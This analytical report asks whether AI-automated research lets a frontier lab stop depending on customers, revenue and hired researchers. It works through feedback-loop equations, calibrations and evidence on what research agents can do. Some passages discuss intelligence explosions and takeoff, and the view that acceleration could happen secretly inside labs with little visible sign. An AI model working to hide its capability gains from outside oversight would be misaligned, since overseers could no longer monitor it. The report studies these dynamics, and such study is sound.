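# Whether automated AI research frees a leading lab from its customers, revenue and hired talent

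## How a lab depends on the outside world, and the claim that automation ends this

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the best existing capability. It needs very large numbers of specialised chips, skilled researchers and a great deal of money, and today it gets most of this from outside. Customers pay to use its models, investors provide money in expectation of future sales, and the lab recruits researchers from the labour market. In recent years labs have begun to hand part of the research to their own models. Some observers therefore expect that a lab whose models do most of its research will need customers, investors and recruits far less than it does now, and that its progress will depend mainly on chips and the quality of its existing models. If they are right, customers, investors and employees would have less influence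 over the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### What a lab does with chips, people and money

Compute is the capacity of AI chips, and the chip-hours they supply. A lab uses it in four ways. It does final training runs, the long computations that produce a model for release. It tests research ideas on smaller or partial runs, and the compute used for these is called experiment compute. It runs finished models for its own purposes, for example as research agents that write and debug code, which is called internal inference. It also runs models for customers, which is called external inference.

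Final training runs take up a small part of research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You (2025) that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute on final runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments. Labs have published almost nothing about their spending on internal inference, which is where automated research would show up in their accounts.

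*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of a lab's research staff between two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Much of what both groups produce is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples, the same capability takes a third of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

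Toner and colleagues add that a working lab has to raise money, hire, and buy or rent hardware. These activities aren't research in the narrow sense, but they connect the company to the outside world. Even if an AI system took over every task of the scientists and engineers, the lab would still have to pay for chips.

### Three external flywheels

An external flywheel is a loop in which a better model brings a lab users, revenue, data or recruits from outside, which help it build the next model. Three such loops matter here.

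A better model attracts more paying customers, their payments fund more compute, and more compute makes the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an economic feedback loop that can operate across a whole economy or within one firm, and they regard its effects within firms as "self-evidently already occurring". Labs' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to figures they cite from the research group Epoch AI, but the labs pay for most of their spending with outside investment. Sales therefore help fund compute both directly, as cash, and indirectly, by giving investors a reason to expect more cash later. A lab that gave up sales would have to replace that money and find another way to persuade investors to supply the rest.

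When people bring their own work to a model, the company can learn which tasks they care about, where the model fails and which answers they keep. It can turn some of this into training material or tests, as far as its privacy terms allow. Nobody outside the labs knows how much this data is worth, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of what labs spend on data. Labs can also make data without users. One lab employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and that he could not have made nearly as many by himself.

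Reputation and pay attract researchers. The lab with the best model and the most chips can offer the most interesting work, and a lab whose valuation is rising can pay in shares that may rise further. The people it recruits then improve the next model. Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures, but these headcounts include salespeople and lawyers and don't show why anyone joined. The labs' bidding for each other's staff makes this cycle plausible, though its strength is a matter of judgement.

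A lab depends on the outside world for customers, revenue and hired talent. In an internal research loop, by contrast, the lab's own models help discover improvements for its next models. This loop already partly exists. Toner and colleagues report that frontier companies use their best models, often before the public has access to them, to help build better ones.

### The claim in two strengths

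In this report, decoupling means that a lab's research progress comes to depend less on outside customers, revenue, data and recruits. People who expect decoupling disagree about how much to expect.

The weak form of the claim is only that progress becomes less sensitive to outside inputs. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose that today a lab with 10% more researchers would make progress 3% faster, and that after automation it would make progress only 1% faster. The elasticity has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, so the lab depends less on hiring researchers. It may still depend just as much on other inputs. If the lab replaces salaried staff with AI agents, it moves spending from wages to chips, and its need for money from customers or investors could stay the same or grow. The weak form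 therefore has to be checked separately for each input.

The strong form of the claim, that a lab could stop selling its best models and still keep or widen its lead, requires much more. The lab would need money from reserves, patient investors, a parent company or a government. It would also need training data that does not come from users of those models, and chips that nobody could take away or make too expensive. Its rivals would have to fail to catch up even while they kept selling models and reinvesting the proceeds.

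The wording leaves room for intermediate cases, because a lab that withholds its best model can still sell the one before it. Labs already use new models in-house for some weeks before release, but this is a very mild case and little evidence of decoupling. A gap of a year or more would be stronger evidence. Toner and colleagues think the gap between internal and public systems might widen if research speeds up, and that a large acceleration could happen "in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects" until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. An outsider who saw only ordinary product releases would then have little reason to conclude that nothing unusual was going on.

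### Automating research, accelerating it and gaining on rivals

Arguments for the strong form of the claim often go from "AI will do the research" to "research will go much faster" and then to "the leader will pull away", but each step needs its own support.

Cunningham and colleagues define R&D as automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They note that a lab might still employ people after that point, because adoption is slow or regulation requires it.

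A lab's research may speed up considerably while people still direct the work. A lab could also replace all of its researchers with AI agents and see little change in speed, if each new improvement is harder to find than the last or if the agents spend their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other inputs from outside the feedback loop. Their rough calibration suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for this, though they appear to be getting stronger.

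Automation widens a lab's lead only if it speeds up the lab more than its rivals. Suppose one lab is six months behind another and automation doubles the pace of both. The follower now needs three months instead of six to reach the leader's present position, so the lead has halved in calendar time, although the gap in capability has not changed. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year it is ahead by eighteen months of progress at the old pace.

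Even if no one disputed that automation speeds up AI research, who benefits would still depend on how quickly methods leak, whether competitors can buy similar agents, and how many chips each of them controls.

### Where the dispute comes from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any AI company existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

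Good writes about machines in general and does not mention firms, competitors or customers. He also assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible without progress slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence to dispute the word "unquestionably", because ideas may become harder to find and the loop may run short of something it cannot produce.

The argument began to include firms in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether a single project could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it "will keep its main improvements to itself" and use them to make its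 own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson described this scenario because he doubted it. It is essentially the strong form of the claim that automation ends a lab's dependence on the outside world.

Hanson's evidence was the career of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a team that did so for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a long head start in a technology that later transformed the economy, but it never came to dominate anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that an effective tool usually takes thousands of minor insights as well as a few key ones, and that the minor ones usually build up across a large community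 of people who make and use such tools. On this account, Engelbart's group lacked the minor insights that the external flywheels supply.

Hanson listed factors that affect how likely one competitor is to dominate. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added several, including recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage, the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Much of the later disagreement is about whether they would.

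A few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Hard Takeoff* that AI could improve very quickly. He compared an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He expected such a process either to "peter out rapidly" or to "go FOOM", his word for an explosive rise in capability, and thought a moderate pace unlikely. One reader objected that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. The objection is fair, because a savings account also compounds, but slowly. Another reader noted that even a very intelligent AI would depend on the human economy for a time, "relying on humans to build parts for it".

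Hanson made a broader reply by reposting his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* during the debate. He argued that specialisation and trade have made the modern world rich, and that people who imagine the future habitually underrate how much each part depends on all the others. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. On this view, a lab that cut itself off would lose more than it gained. The argument is hard to apply to a frontier lab because a lab can keep its discoveries to itself without cutting itself off. It can buy chips, read everyone else's published research and sell last year's model while using its best one in-house.

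*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a company of roughly this kind. Its fictional lab, OpenBrain, builds models that are good at AI research, uses them first for its own research, and at one stage holds back its strongest system while the public uses weaker ones. The scenario gave many readers a concrete example of the strong form of the claim. But it is a forecast written as a story, so it can show how this could happen but is not evidence that it will.

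### Three possible outcomes

The evidence on each input bears on three outcomes. One is entrenchment, in which a lead persists because having it makes it easier to keep. Entrenchment requires a strong internal research loop, results that stay inside the company, and enough chips to keep the loop running.

Alternatively, the advantage could move to the companies or states that own the AI chips and data centres, whether or not they train models. If capable research agents become cheap and widely available, good researchers will stop being scarce and chips will become scarcer in comparison. The owner of the machines a lab rents might then raise the price or train a competing model. A lab that owns its data centres would be in a much better position.

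It is also possible that neither happens. Automation might speed up research at several labs at once, while leaks and imitation keep them close together. Labs might also still need customers, data and a few exceptional people too much to withdraw from the market. Leadership would then continue to change hands, but more often.

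## The internal research loop and the business loop in one model

Which of these outcomes is most likely depends partly on how strong a lab's internal research loop is compared with the loop that runs through its customers. Cunningham and colleagues describe both loops in one set of equations. Most of the values needed for the equations are unknown, so they can't show which outcome to expect. But they let us ask separately whether a lab could keep accelerating without sales and whether it would gain anything by giving them up.

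### How research and revenue feed each other

The equations start with algorithmic efficiency, A. By 2026, for example, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. The pace of new improvements depends on the number of researchers and on A itself, since earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or use up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, easy ideas have run out fast enough that steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

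Capability (C) is what a trained model can do. It rises with algorithmic efficiency, training compute (T) and data (D). Once models are good enough to help with research, they speed up the search for improvements, which closes the internal research loop. The search also uses experiment compute (E) and inference compute (K) for research agents.

In the business loop, a more capable model raises output, Y, which pays for more training compute, data, experiments and agents. The paper allows Y to be the revenue of a single AI firm, which is the useful reading here. It also suggests that Y can be read as the whole budget a lab can raise, from investors as well as customers. A lab could then give up its customers without losing Y, if investors would fund progress that it was not yet selling.

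Growing investment accounts for a good part of recent AI progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), multiplies three yearly trends. A dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, investment in AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these raise effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, about elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year.

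### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A feedback loop does not by itself make progress accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. By Cunningham and colleagues' test, acceleration is self-sustaining if A's growth rate increases as A increases. Otherwise, progress gradually slows unless the lab keeps adding inputs from outside the loops.

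In the model, the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more capability brings 0.5% more revenue, 1% more revenue brings 1% more investment in training chips, and 1% more training chips bring 1% more capability. A 1% gain in capability then leads to a further 0.5% gain through the loop.

When several loops share the same parts, the calculation is longer, but it reduces to a sum of three terms. Let e(C, A) stand for the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and likewise for other pairs, and let ΔA stand for the rate at which the lab finds new improvements. The terms are:

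- Core research: e(ΔA, C) × e(C, A) ÷ (1 − e(ΔA, A))
- Training and data: e(Y, C) × (e(C, T) + e(C, D))
- Research compute: e(Y, C) × e(C, A) × (e(ΔA, E) + e(ΔA, K)) ÷ (1 − e(ΔA, A))

Acceleration sustains itself if the three add up to more than 1.

The core research term represents the internal research loop. Its numerator is the extra discovery a lab gets because better algorithms have improved its models. Its denominator is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. If e(ΔA, A) is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency brings only 0.5% more new improvements, and growth will slow unless something else makes up the other 0.5%. Dividing by this shortfall gives the share of it that the research loop covers.

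The training-and-data term represents the revenue loop, in which a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for a bigger training run and more data. This loop needs no algorithmic research, so if its term alone exceeded 1, a lab could accelerate without discovering better algorithms.

The research-compute term covers the route that needs both research and customers. Better algorithms make a better model, which brings in more revenue, and the lab spends that revenue on experiments and research agents that find still better algorithms.

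### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Both columns use e(ΔA, A) = 0.5, e(C, A) = 1, e(C, T) = 1, e(C, D) = 0.2 and e(Y, C) = 0.5. In both, the elasticity of discovery is 0.2 with respect to experiment compute and 0.1 with respect to inference compute. The columns differ only in the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability, which is 0.2 in one and 0.55 in the other.

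| Term | Discovery responds weakly to capability (0.2) | Discovery responds strongly to capability (0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Core research | 0.2 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.55 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Training and data | 0.5 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Research compute | 0.5 × 1 × (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With the weak response, the lab accelerates only because it has a business. Its research loop contributes 0.4 and its business 0.9, and neither is enough alone. If the lab stopped selling and no investor replaced the money, the sum would fall to 0.4 and progress would slow.

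With the strong response, the core research term is 1.1, so the lab could stop selling and still accelerate, but it would go faster with the revenue. Each 1% of extra compute for training, experiments and agents raises the rate of discovery by 0.85%. Of this, 0.55% comes from training, which makes the models better researchers, and 0.3% comes from experiments and agents. If revenue let the lab double its chips for all three uses, discovery would immediately become about 80% faster. A lab that withheld its models to protect its secrets would give up that gain, which a rival that kept selling might still get.

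The same doubling speeds up discovery by only about 41% at the lab with the weak response, where each 1% of extra compute speeds up discovery by 0.5%. In this example, making the models better researchers lets the lab accelerate without customers, but it also means that each extra dollar of revenue spent on compute does more for the lab's research. This is a reason to doubt that automation makes revenue matter less, though it assumes that the elasticities stay the same as the lab grows.

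Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reached a similar threshold. He divides the research gain that better AI passes on to its successors by the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if this number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1. In his basic model, more compute or spending speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the number is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues count revenue towards their threshold because, in their model, better AI brings in money for more compute, whereas Burtsev treats the scale of research as given. Both accounts imply that fast progress doesn't prove a lab has a self-sustaining loop, since a lab with enough money can improve quickly without one.

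### What the available numbers imply

To evaluate the condition numerically, Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops and keep only the core research term, mainly for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower. The full condition would need five more elasticities, including the response of revenue to capability and the response of discovery to experiment compute.

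They combine people, experiments and agents into one quantity, research effort, and rewrite the core term as the product of three numbers. One is the return to research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. They assume both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Another is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and assume that better algorithms raise it just as more training compute does. On that assumption, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

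The remaining number is how much research effort rises with each point of capability. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this number, so it calculates how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, research effort has to triple for efficiency to triple again. The 7 points gained from one tripling of efficiency must therefore triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

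For comparison, they estimate that each point has recently been worth about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

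The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is based on staff's reports about themselves and covers only people's tasks, which are just part of research effort. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points separate two other models. A survey of technical workers by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would give only 2% to 4% a point. But 9% is an average over a period in which the early models probably helped very little, so the latest points may well be worth more. The authors expect the value of a point to keep rising.

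The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year, but they also list a tenfold estimate for the whole process of making a model. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 9%, level with the estimate; at tenfold it would be about 7%. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. But effort may have been growing faster lately, which would raise the threshold again if progress stayed the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months, though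 it didn't give the share itself.

Another formula in the paper allows a rough check. If labs spend their research money efficiently, the value of a capability point equals the share of research spending that goes on running agents, multiplied by the value of a better agent compared with more agents. Estimates from 2023 put the second factor at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold of 15% a point, a lab would have to spend half of its research budget on running agents at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower. The present share is probably low, according to the paper. The check is weak because the 2023 estimates combine two studies of older models on different tasks, but it suggests that a lab could reach the threshold only by spending heavily on running agents, and it would need the money to do so.

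Leaving out the business also makes the test harder to pass. At 9% a point, the core research term is about 0.6. If the two business terms added up to more than 0.4, the full condition would already hold, even though the research loop alone falls short. Nobody has estimated those terms for a lab, and doing so is first on the paper's list of future work. The calibration is therefore evidence that labs cannot yet accelerate on research alone, but it does not show whether a lab with its customers is already accelerating.

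### Research ability and the abilities customers pay for

So far C has covered everything a model can do, but the skills that help with AI research may differ from those customers want. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms "narrow capability" and the abilities that affect economic output "broad capability". Only narrow capability enters the core research term. A lab's models could become much better at making training cheaper without getting better at running a sales team or reading a medical scan.

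Research tasks of this kind are often easy to check. A timed run shows whether a change makes training faster, so a lab can let its agents try many changes and keep the ones that work. It can take months to learn whether a business plan was good, and suitable training data may be scarce. The authors think narrow capability is more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad capability.

They give a separate condition for broad capability, which depends on whether better algorithms keep improving it by as much as before. In the invented example with the strong response, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 1.05%, just over the 1% needed for acceleration. If each 1% rise also makes efficiency 0.1% less effective at improving broad capability, the total for broad capability falls to 0.95%. The lab's research then accelerates, but the improvement in its products does not.

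Such a split would help hide the lab's progress from outsiders, but it would also weaken its business. If revenue depends on broad capability and that stops improving, both business terms shrink towards zero. The lab with the weak response would drop from 1.3 towards 0.4 and stop accelerating. The lab with the strong response would keep going, but it would need reserves or investors who valued research progress that customers weren't paying for.

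In practice the two kinds of capability overlap, and the authors call their clean division a strong simplification. Coding, for example, is useful in AI research, and customers also buy it. An agent working on a narrow benchmark might also find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Labs' revenue has grown rapidly, which shows that customers have found recent models worth paying for, but there is less effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no impact from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

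### Simplifications that matter for a lab

The business terms assume that 1% more revenue brings 1% more investment in every kind of compute and in data. For a single firm, they also assume that its purchases hardly affect prices, which is reasonable for a small buyer. But if several labs use rising revenue to bid for the same chips, each dollar buys less, and both terms are smaller than the equations imply. The equations also describe one lab or one economy, with no rivals to copy its discoveries.

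The elasticities may not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training far more than others, which would produce growth spurts. If two processes each make up half the cost of training and agents can improve only one of them, they can cut the total cost by at most half. The condition might hold during the spurt and fail once the other process limited further progress. How well extra agents can make up for scarce experiment compute is a similar problem, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as unresolved.

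Early evidence on agents fits this pattern. METR set an agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and compared the cost of its progress with the roughly $2,500 that human contributors needed for each 1% of speed-up. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The test covered one agent on one task, and the cost of human work was estimated from interviews, but the result suggests that a lab cannot expect discoveries to keep pace with spending on more copies of the same agent.

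*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a way to describe such a limit by separating capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Higher efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, but it does not let them do tasks they couldn't do before. A single number for C doesn't distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related doubt about models that use historical growth rates to predict what happens after full automation. Those rates come from years of ordinary hiring, and each agent might contribute much less if many were suddenly added to work in parallel.

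The most serious weakness in the strong form of the claim is training compute. The calibration treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from Gundlach and colleagues (2025). Efficiency in pretraining, the long first stage of training, had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some algorithms apparently pay off only in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would reach a ceiling, and further discoveries would not help until it bought more. It would need money for those chips however good its automated researchers were.

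The paper also suggests why this might be less of an obstacle than it looks. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. A lab that could not expand would have a reason to direct its agents towards methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. Nobody has tested how far a frontier lab could get that way.

### A more general theory, and the time each cycle takes

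The sum of three terms is a special case of a more general result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models several research sectors at once. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. As in the model of a single lab, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

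In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. The result looks far more dramatic than the finding that labs are still below their threshold because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps researchers now.

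The simulation also doesn't show that a lab could do this alone, since it includes some automation in other sectors and an economy that reinvests its gains. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which drew on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Halperin and Houlden, estimates the chance that each of three loops would sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but they imply that a lab relying only on its own software would depend on the least certain loop. For the other two, it needs chip designers and manufacturers, whom it has to pay.

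Most of this work pays little attention to how long each cycle of a loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth cannot reach infinity at a definite date unless the cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth that never reaches infinity can still be faster than exponential. For a lab, a cycle includes finding an improvement, training a new model with it, checking the result and putting the model to work as a researcher.

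In Burtsev's equations, this delay limits how much spending can accelerate progress. However much research a lab pays for, an extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number were 1.5 and a cycle took six months, the extra gain could grow by at most half every six months. A lab already close to that limit would get little further acceleration from more revenue unless it also shortened the cycle.

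## Hired researchers and the agents that replace part of their work

The calibration above did not separate the work of researchers from that of agents. Whether a lab now needs its hired researchers less depends on which parts of the work agents have taken over and how well they do them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people do at a frontier lab and groups them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The list is modelled on O\*NET, which economists use to divide about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.

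### What agents do in each phase

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's own coding agents by these phases. It measures output in tokens, the fragments of words a language model produces. Such records show what researchers ask agents to do, but not whether the resulting research is good.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of agents' research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on rented chips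 and full web access for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

Agents have advanced furthest in engineering. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent output in January and has grown since. The agents in the NeurIPS test also did all the engineering without human help, except with one fault in the software that ran them. They were much weaker at choosing data, and one of the graders' main objections was that they relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

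OpenAI's researchers also used agents much more in August than in January to monitor training runs and get technical help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. In the NeurIPS test, four rented machines kept crashing until the agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem.

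The record on analysis is mixed. When a second model seemed to reverse the main finding of the agent working on tables, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But after a few of its ideas for a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the researcher who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

Both agents also communicated badly. Their papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection, and both graders found the writing hard to follow. One paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15. This weakness may matter less inside a lab because, as Epoch AI points out, future agents might not need to write summaries for one another as people do.

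The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses in the design phase reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When quick experiments went against these hypotheses, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of looking for a new approach. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

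Anthropic has more favourable evidence about smaller choices. It compared the next steps its models and researchers chose during research sessions. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. These findings are compatible, because an agent can choose the next experiment well and still fail to notice that the whole project needs a fresh start.

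People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of agent output at OpenAI. This is weak evidence by itself, since a one-sentence decision may take thousands of lines of code to carry out. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

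The NeurIPS test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The team disclosed that some of its core members already doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed many of the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models. It is unclear how much open-ended research a lab needs. If a lab can make most of its progress by raising scores on well-specified tasks, where agents already do well, the agents' poor judgement about whole projects may not hold it back much.

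### How much of the work this adds up to

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about one agent running around the clock for each researcher on each working day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

The median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculated the daily figures at the API prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs may be lower. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

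OpenAI also measured how often the agents succeeded and how much help they needed. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably take and used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Among successful tasks that would probably have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Agents that need this help can still save a great deal of labour, but the lab has to employ people who know when to step in.

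OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures automation on a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI adds nothing, and at level 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Epoch AI labels "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than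 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two thirds was at level 3.

Anthropic produced the ratings by examining Slack messages and other internal work records. Epoch AI describes its own ratings on the scale as "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The rise over six months is large enough that moderate errors in rating would not erase it. But the index measures shares of work rather than contributions to progress. If the people at Anthropic make a few decisions that determine whether everything else is useful, the index could rise much further without making them dispensable.

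### Whether the research has become faster

In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI had made them four times as productive, the figure used in the calibration above. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

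Such figures are poor evidence. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people judge their own productivity badly. The October figure came from informal Slack polls, which staff answered with little effort. METR's own survey of technical workers, noted above, found much smaller gains.

The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's training, computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025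 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The pace before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look faster.

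*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

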